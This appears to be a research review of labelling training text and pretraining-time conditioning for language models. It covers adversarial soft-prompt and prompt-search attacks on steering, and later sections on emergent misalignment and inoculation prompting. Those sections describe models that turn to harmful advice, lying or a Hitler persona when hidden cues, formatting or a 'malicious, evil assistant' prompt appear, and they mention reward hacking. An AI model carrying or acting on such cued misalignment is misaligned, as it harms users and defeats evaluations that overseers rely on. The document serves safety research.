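Work on labelling reliable text seems to focus mostly on memorisation. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mixed invented biographies with unrelated text and found that putting a special token in front of the biographies helped models memorise more of them. That is useful if the marked text is true, but a model that remembers more facts won't necessarily state fewer falsehoods. The same paper cites a finding by Weller and colleagues (2024) that wording such as "according to Wikipedia" in a prompt makes ordinary language models quote their pretraining text more.

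With a reputable label, a model can also make false claims in the style of a reputable source. Fan and colleagues gave one of their models the address of a medical news site and the opening "Paris is known for". The model credited the city with discovering insulin and the X-ray, which were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. With a fashion-blog label and γ at 2, another model wrote that Julius Caesar's killers objected to his taste in makeup. These are selected examples from small models, but the problem is general. A label for source or subject makes the output resemble text with that label, whether or not the result is true. To reduce false statements directly, the label would have to record whether each passage is true, and scoring every passage for truth is much harder than recording its address.

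### A separate channel for content labels

The labels that Castillo and colleagues use for their model, Mancelle-3B, describe each passage's content. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable subject or style. The procedure is:

1. Cut the training text into segments of 128 tokens.
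2. Run Google's Gemma 3 over each segment on its own and record which of 65,536 features are active.
3. Discard features that are unclear or too common or rare, and group the rest into 844 units.
4. Describe the segment by up to 48 units that are strongly present and up to 48 that are absent.
5. Feed this description to an encoder, and train a decoder to predict the segment's text while reading the encoder's output.

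To steer the model, a developer can compute a description from examples of text with and without a given topic, or have a small trained network produce one from a sentence about the topic.

The text can't alter the encoder's output, and in a model that reads from left to right, later text can't alter the internal representation of an earlier good token either. But a good token competes for the model's attention with every word of the prompt, and it may be far from the sentence the model is writing. Mancelle's decoder, by contrast, has separate attention connections to the encoder in every layer and receives a new description with each segment. A user also can't imitate the description by typing.

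The richer labels give the model more reason to use them. If Y is a segment, C the text before it and F its description, the lowest loss that any model can reach is the entropy H(Y | C) without the description and H(Y | C, F) with it. The difference between them,

$$H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid C,F)=I(Y;F\mid C),$$

is the mutual information, or how much the description reveals about the segment that the earlier text doesn't. A good-or-bad token can reveal very little. If 3% of sentences are bad, the token carries at most 0.19 bits per sentence, or about 1.6 bits over the eight or so sentences in a Mancelle segment. A choice of 12 units out of 844 can carry almost 90 bits, although the earlier text makes much of that predictable.

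Castillo and colleagues increase the difference further by splicing documents together. At 15% of segment boundaries, they replace the continuation with one from another document, so the text might jump from gardening to tax law. The new segment's description lists as absent the units that the original continuation would have had. An adversarial prompt creates the same kind of conflict, because the text suggests one continuation and the label another. The 2023 models, which were trained with good and bad tokens, saw few such examples.

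It is less clear that splicing causes the model's robustness. In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models, splicing increased steering at full strength by 12.2% without affecting fluency, but models with and without it resisted an automated prompt search about equally well. The researchers attributed this to the small models being poor at following instructions, including the attacker's.

The text can still reach the channel indirectly. When a developer doesn't supply a description, Mancelle predicts one for the next segment from what it has written so far. Steering blends this prediction with the developer's description, and at the full strength used in the attack tests, the developer's description replaces the prediction entirely. A developer who wanted to rule out only insults would need to leave most of the description to the model, which would give an adversary's text some influence.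 The version closest to this, which only blocks units that conflict with the developer's description, steered less strongly, with a topic score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.31 for full replacement.

### Attacks on the channel

These tests measure steering, not harmful output. Each test steers a model towards an ordinary topic, such as ecological interactions, while the model answers an unrelated question. The attacker tries to remove the topic without making the reply less fluent. A model judge scores how strongly the topic appears. The judge agreed exactly with human raters 60% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 54% of the time.

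Two of the attacks don't need the target's weights. In GEPA, a language model suggests up to eight additions per topic and keeps those that lower the score. A stronger attack trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write the addition, using 40 rounds of 16 attempts. The other attacks use the weights to optimise a soft prompt, which is a sequence of four input vectors that don't have to correspond to real words. In one version, each vector must be a mixture of the vectors for real tokens, and in the other it can take any value.

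The closest competitor is Pythia-2.8B, the older model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned to follow steering instructions. Qwen2.5-3B is a much stronger model that received the instructions without such training. The table gives each model's average topic score before and after the attack:

| Attack | Mancelle-3B | Fine-tuned Pythia | Qwen with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.24 → 0.32 |
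| Reinforcement learning | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.22 → 0.27 |
| Soft prompt, mixtures of real tokens | 1.36 → 1.24 | 1.68 → 0.56 | 1.25 → 0.63 |
| Soft prompt, free | 1.30 → 1.06 | 1.66 → 0.56 | 1.25 → 0.56 |

Under the GEPA attack, the fine-tuned Pythia lost a larger share of its score than Mancelle, but it started high enough to still finish ahead. Mancelle scored higher after each of the other attacks.

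The share of its score that a model keeps also understates the damage, because replies without any steering score about 0.28. If we subtract 0.28 from every score, Mancelle kept about 77% of its steering under the free soft prompt, the fine-tuned Pythia kept about 20%, and Qwen kept almost none under GEPA.

Some of Mancelle's resistance to the text attacks could come from ignoring instructions. GEPA's additions are mostly polite requests to avoid a subject, and a model that is bad at following requests will resist them for that reason alone. Mancelle's replies were somewhat less relevant to the question than those of the other two models. Soft prompts are better evidence because they don't depend on the model understanding a request. Giving the attacker four times as many optimisation steps in the free version didn't lower Mancelle's score further.

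Each Mancelle token selects 15 vectors, one at the input and 14 that feed into later layers. In the free soft prompt attack, the researchers let the attacker choose only the input vector and derived the others from it, since the other models have no such extra vectors. When the attacker could set all 15, the topic score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, close to the score without steering. No typed text could produce most of those vectors, so this matters only when an attacker can run a modified copy of the model. An attacker with that access could also subtract the topic's direction from the model's activations. This removed up to 39% of Mancelle's topic score while fluency stayed above 80% of its starting level. Several of the other steering methods resisted this attack at least as well.

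To prevent harm, a developer would want to steer a model away from something, and there is less evidence on that. Castillo and colleagues found that reversing a topic's description suppressed the topic with less loss of fluency than other methods. But when they described in words what the model should avoid, the network that turns sentences into descriptions steered the model towards it. Their tests show how hard it is to remove a wanted topic, but they didn't attack the suppressed models to see how hard it is to bring back an unwanted one.

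### What the baselines rule out

The fine-tuned Pythia was trained on the same 361,000 steered conversations as Mancelle, so those conversations alone can't explain Mancelle's greater resistance to soft prompts. But the two models differed in both pretraining text and architecture.

The 400-million-parameter comparison removes most of those differences. It includes two conventional models, one nearly the same size as the small Mancelle and one with the same decoder but no encoder. After every attack on the input, the small Mancelle had a higher topic score than the conventional models, but it also started much higher. No steering method on either conventional model scored above 0.91 before the attack, and those models kept about as large a share of their scores as Mancelle did. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the channel makes steering stronger, but weak evidence that it makes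 steering of a given strength harder to remove.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the channel from that of the labels, because the conventional models never received the content descriptions in any form. One version of Pythia came closer to providing this control. It received up to four of the units as a written list in its prompt, and it kept 73% of its topic score under GEPA and 36% under the free soft prompt, but it saw those labels only in fine-tuning. The comparison still lacks a model that reads the same descriptions as ordinary tokens in its text from the start of pretraining.

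### What the channel costs

Steering at full strength modestly lowered the quality of Mancelle's replies. A combined score for fluency and relevance fell from 1.33 to 1.19 out of 2. Fluency alone was 0.97, compared with 1.08 for the fine-tuned Pythia and 1.57 for Qwen. The attacks hardly changed it.

Steering also affects accuracy. When Mancelle was steered towards loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is expensive, it classified the beef as a high-risk trading asset. Larger models have this problem too. To make the steered conversations, the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to answer questions in the style of a random topic without changing any correct answer. On questions with a single correct answer, 14.6% of the steered replies contradicted the unsteered one, and the researchers removed them.

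General ability fell more than the main comparison suggests. On a set of standard tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0, Mancelle-3B scored 0.317, slightly below the 0.338 of a version of Pythia that had the same fine-tuning without the steered conversations. The researchers attribute this difference to repeating the training text nearly ten times. But the small Mancelle scored only 0.154, while the conventional model with the same decoder scored 0.213. Repetition can't easily explain that gap, because both models trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. The training settings weren't quite identical, so the channel may not be responsible for all of it.

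Labelling text by content also takes a lot of computation, whereas labelling it by web address takes none. Describing the training text used 5% to 10% of the computing budget for Mancelle-3B, and the share was that low only because the model saw the same text many times. For a run without repetition, the researchers estimate that labelling would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

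## Conditioning during pretraining compared with fine-tuning

Adding labels in pretraining means training a new model from scratch, so a developer who already has a model would rather add them in fine-tuning. Researchers have tried this since at least 2020. In direct comparisons, labels have worked better when added in pretraining, but the models given labels earlier were usually also trained on more labelled text.

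### Labels added in fine-tuning

*RealToxicityPrompts* tested attribute conditioning, an early version of training-time conditioning. The paper trained GPT-2 further on documents that each began with a token labeling them toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic token before each prompt at generation time. This reduced toxicity less than training GPT-2 further on only non-toxic documents.

Quark, a method by Lu and colleagues (2022), labels the model's own output. The model generates a batch of texts, a scorer ranks them, and each band of the ranking gets its own token. The model then trains on these texts with their tokens, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and generates the next batch when prompted with the token for the best band. Lu and colleagues reported less toxicity than with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The standard for the best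 token can rise from round to round, whereas the good token in a fixed corpus always stands for the same threshold.

Other methods have the model predict the label. Jain and colleagues (2024) began each training reply with a token that marked it as a refusal or an answer. The developer can then change the refusal rate without retraining by setting how probable the refusal token must be before the model refuses. Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write a "red flag" token whenever its reply was harmful or about to become so, and software can stop the reply at that point. They reported better robustness in long contexts and against attacks that fine-tune the model.

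### Labels for all, half or a tenth of the text

Korbak and colleagues compared pretraining and fine-tuning with good and bad tokens directly. They took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and trained them on the remaining text with labels. Every model therefore trained on the same total amount of text. These are the unprompted scores for personal information:

| Part of training with labels | Labelled tokens | Matches per character |
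|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% | About 330 million | 0.0023 |

According to the paper's main text, the last model was fine-tuned on 3.3 billion tokens. This must be a mistake, because 3.3 billion is the whole training budget and the figure captions give 330 million. The paper also describes labelling throughout pretraining as two to three times as effective as the shorter fine-tuning, but 0.0023 is only 1.8 times 0.0013.

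Fine-tuning with labels didn't match labelling throughout pretraining on any of the three tasks. The gap was large for toxicity and personal information, and on both tasks the models labelled throughout were also significantly more robust to the ten-round prompt search. For personal information, the average score of the model labelled throughout took ten rounds to reach the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

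This comparison changes the amount of labelled text as well as its timing. A model with labels for only the last tenth of training gets a tenth as many as one with labels throughout, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. To test timing alone, a researcher would have to give two models the same number of labels, early in one and late in the other. Korbak and colleagues plot something close to this for toxicity in an appendix, with labels in either the first or the second half of training, but draw no conclusion from it.

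Short fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because the model had to learn two new tokens. Each token's vector started as the average of the existing ones plus a little noise, but performance still dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, which is 30% of the shorter run and 6% of the longer one. For personal information, the longer run also used a fifth of the pretraining run's learning rate and twice its batch size, so the model's weights probably changed less in response to each label.

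In another respect, the comparison gave fine-tuning an advantage. The researchers used 10% or 50% of the training budget for it, whereas the instruction-tuning work they cite used 0.2% to 1.6%. Fine-tuning on labelled text would presumably have done worse with a more typical amount.

The largest omission from the comparison is reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues tried it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but left it out because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was already a common way to align models, so the claim that labelled pretraining beats standard practice is based on a comparison with only part of that practice. Their poor results from one small setup are weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't match labelled pretraining.

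### Harm tags in pretraining or only in fine-tuning

*Safety Pretraining* makes a similar comparison with harm tags. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for a model trained with tags from the start of pretraining, and about 30% for a model that had ordinary pretraining and saw tags only in instruction tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning, even with a tag, doesn't eliminate unsafe behaviour that a model learned in pretraining.

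The tag's timing probably explains only part of this gap. The 8% figure matches the result for the full recipe, which also includes rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Those additions cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0% even without a tag, and the other model's pretraining seems to have had none of them.

A rough correction is to compare each tagged model with an untagged one that had similar pretraining data. Tagging in pretraining, together with SafeBeam (the search that drops continuations with a high tag probability), cut the rate by 58%, from 20.0% to 8.4%. Tagging in fine-tuning cut it by about 23%, from 38.8% to about 30%. The corrected comparison still favours pretraining, but by much less than the original one. It assumes that the fine-tuned model also used SafeBeam, which the paper doesn't state.

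The amount of tagged text also differed. Pretraining put tags throughout the harmful part of a huge corpus, while instruction tuning apparently included only a small set of tagged replies. A cleaner experiment would give both models the same rewritten and refusal data and vary only the training stage at which the tagged text appears.

### When to start

Sam and colleagues tested when to introduce safety data during pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, starting with web text that had passed a safety filter. They added the rewritten text, refusals and other safety data from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. One set of models also got harm tags, and another got the safety data without them. All models then received the same instruction tuning, followed in one test by training on mathematics problems.

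The best starting point depended on how the researchers sampled from the model:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised suffix added to the request | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained without the safety data was the least safe, even though all its pretraining text was filtered. The result after mathematics training is less certain than it appears in the table. The best starting point is 20% in the paper's main text, 0% or 20% in a figure caption, and 20% to 60% in the abstract. The differences between them are probably small.

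Sam and colleagues suggest that delaying the safety data may help under ordinary sampling because the model can first learn general language and facts without interference. They suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because the model has more time to learn to associate the tag with harmful text. As evidence, they cite the clearer internal separation of safe from harmful text in models trained with the tag from the start.

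The suffix test doesn't fit that explanation, because a tag that gives a better warning should also help SafeBeam against optimised suffixes. Chance differences between pretraining runs could be responsible. The paper reports variation over five seeds for ordinary sampling but treats SafeBeam's results as deterministic, so the seeds evidently apply to sampling and not to separate pretraining runs.

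Starting earlier also means training on more safety data, which was in the mix for 600 billion tokens with a start at 0%, 480 billion at 20%, and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, so timing must matter too. However, the same pattern would appear if timing had no effect and the ideal amount of safety data were somewhere in the middle. Varying when a fixed amount of safety data appears in pretraining would separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

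Delaying the safety data didn't improve general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when the safety data started at 0% of pretraining, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with no safety data. Most of the difference between 37.2% and 36.1% comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the model with safety data from the start scored 12.7% and the model without any scored 6.0%. Filtering removes facts along with harmful text, and rewritten versions of that text may have restored some of them.

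By contrast, Korbak and colleagues' models did worse when labels came only in the second half of training. The unlabelled first half of the 2023 corpus contained toxic text and personal details, so the models learned to imitate both before they were trained on any labels. In the timing study, the models were trained only on filtered text before the safety data was introduced. The results may therefore depend on whether a model first learns to imitate bad text without labels, rather than on how early the labels appear. Neither study tests this directly, but it would take little effort to act on, since a developer could hold back the worst text until labelled versions were ready.

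### Bad behaviour behind a cue

Even with earlier labelling, a model trained to write bad text after a bad label still has the ability and tendency to write it, and something other than the label might trigger that tendency. The best evidence for this concern comes from a fine-tuning method called inoculation prompting.

Researchers developed inoculation prompting in response to emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also gave harmful advice, lied and supported extreme views on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting adds to the bad training examples a prompt that requests or explains the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and omits it when the model is in use. The prompt works much like a label that marks text as bad. Because the prompt can account for the bad behaviour,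 training has less effect on how the model behaves without it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether the bad behaviour was really gone. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with 100 answers per question. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data, for instance an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. They tried this after inoculation prompting and after other ways of reducing emergent misalignment:

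| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4.1) | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The second result is weak, since 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The third used a method close to inoculation prompting, except that the explanation varies between examples and appears in the user's message. The models looked safe until the researchers added a similar explanation to unrelated questions. Control models trained on secure code had near-zero rates with or without the explanation. But the effect was specific to GPT-4.1. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time with the same explanation.

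Inoculation prompting gave similar results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Afterwards, even harmless system prompts, such as one describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking", led to misaligned answers. These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a model trained on secure code, so the inoculated training on insecure code must have caused it.

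A cue can also make the behaviour more common than it would be without inoculation. Models trained on one dataset learn to answer as Hitler when a question has an unusual format. Without inoculation, the models gave his name as their own in 31% of answers to such questions. With inoculation, most did so rarely or never when they had no system prompt, but nearly always when they had the training prompt. A bad token should likewise make toxic output more common than it would be without conditional training, since that training concentrates toxic text after the token.

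Most of these prompts took no search to find, and a user with no hostile intent could type some of them, so the higher rate could also occur in ordinary use.

### Which prompts act as cues

A developer could block the original training prompt, but many other prompts can have the same effect. With the Hitler dataset, the training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling the model to be funny when roleplaying, or never to adopt unexpected characters, could also make it claim to be Hitler. Results varied widely between training runs. When told to be funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of answers. With a different training prompt, only close paraphrases had the same effect, so the number of accidental triggers depends heavily on the training prompt's wording.

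In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what the effective cues have in common. They fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on bad advice, again with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

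They then tried a range of other system prompts and compared the model's internal activations just before each reply with its average activations on the training examples. To see how well this similarity predicted a prompt's effect, they used Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Behaviour and model size | Similar activations | Similar text |
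|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The training prompt in the experiment on capitals was "You always capitalize your responses." Text similarity probably did so badly there because an instruction not to use capitals closely resembles one to use them.

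The researchers chose the network layer whose activations predicted best, which could exaggerate the advantage over text, although according to a figure caption they used a held-out set of prompts to choose it. They note that their results are correlational, so similar activations may accompany the behaviour without causing it. Even so, the method could help a developer decide which prompts to test. It requires access to the model's weights and a record of the bad training examples.

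A high rate of undesirable output with a cue doesn't always mean that training created the problem. The 48.1% figure comes from a prompt that openly asks for malice, and a model with no bad fine-tuning might sometimes comply too. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) recommends correcting for the original model's behaviour under the same prompt. In one of its experiments, inoculation created no clear new cue after this correction. The harmless prompts in the insecure-code experiment had no such effect on the original model, so they pass the same check.

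### Control tokens as cues

Kwon's and Dubiński's teams both worked with fine-tuned chat models, so their results apply only indirectly to models pretrained with tokens that mark text as good or bad. Pretraining with these tokens may create fewer accidental cues, because a control token shares no words with anything a user types and good text has its own label. In the insecure-code experiment, by contrast, every training example paired a system prompt with insecure code. None showed good behaviour with a different system prompt, so the model could have learned to associate system prompts in general with bad behaviour.

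A reserved token can't prevent ordinary text from having a similar effect inside the model. If similar activations matter more than similar wording, a toxic prompt might put the model in much the same state as the bad token does. This would help explain why the 2023 prompt search kept finding better prompts even though the adversary could never use that token. Korbak and colleagues' models are small enough to test this with little compute, by comparing the activations after effective prompts with those after the bad token.

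The same problem can also occur without a label. The model in the first row of the table of misaligned answers was trained without a deliberate label, but it learned to associate bad behaviour with code formatting from a mixture of good and bad data. Pretraining corpora also mix good and bad data. A developer who uses control tokens knows at least one cue and can measure how the model behaves after it, whereas a model trained on unlabelled text may have cues that nobody thinks to test.

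The objection is therefore stronger when conditioning is compared with filtering than with ordinary training on the same text, at least for technical knowledge, because a cue cannot make a model produce knowledge it never learned.

### Limits of the evidence and ways to narrow the cue

Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale supervised fine-tuning in an artificial setting. They didn't test reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has used inoculation prompting. They report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning setup, and that the company began using it to train Claude. Those tests didn't include the training prompt, so they don't show whether that prompt or a similar one would bring the misaligned behaviour back.

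Reinforcement learning may leave weaker cues because the model trains on its own output. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt and then fine-tuned it on them. When they repeated the training prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Harmless and opposite-meaning variants of the prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. In a similar experiment, training on a model's own answers instead of another model's helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but didn't help Qwen3-32B.

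Written reasoning in the training data may also help, because it gives an innocent explanation for each false answer. With the training prompt in place, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training without reasoning and 3.1% after training with it. But most of that reduction may have another cause, because the rate also fell to 6.3% when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning before training.

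Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that inoculation works better for behaviour that a model doesn't already associate with malice. The training at Anthropic targeted reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, and that seems less inherently malicious than adopting Hitler's persona. Inoculation often eliminates the bad behaviour when no cue is present, and they still consider it useful as long as developers don't treat a clean result on standard tests as proof of safety.

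Prompts that inoculate better may also become stronger cues for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani (2026), who fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. The prompts that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use also brought it back most reliably.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes several ways to make the cue more specific. Its main method made the unwanted behaviour appear less often in other contexts, but the model still showed it on request. Replacing some of the bad replies under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened the cue further, though a substantial amount of the behaviour remained. Another version trained the model on bad replies when the prompt included a password and on some clean replies when it had only the inoculation prompt. The unwanted behaviour was then much less common without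 the correct password. This makes inoculation more like a control token that only the developer can enter.
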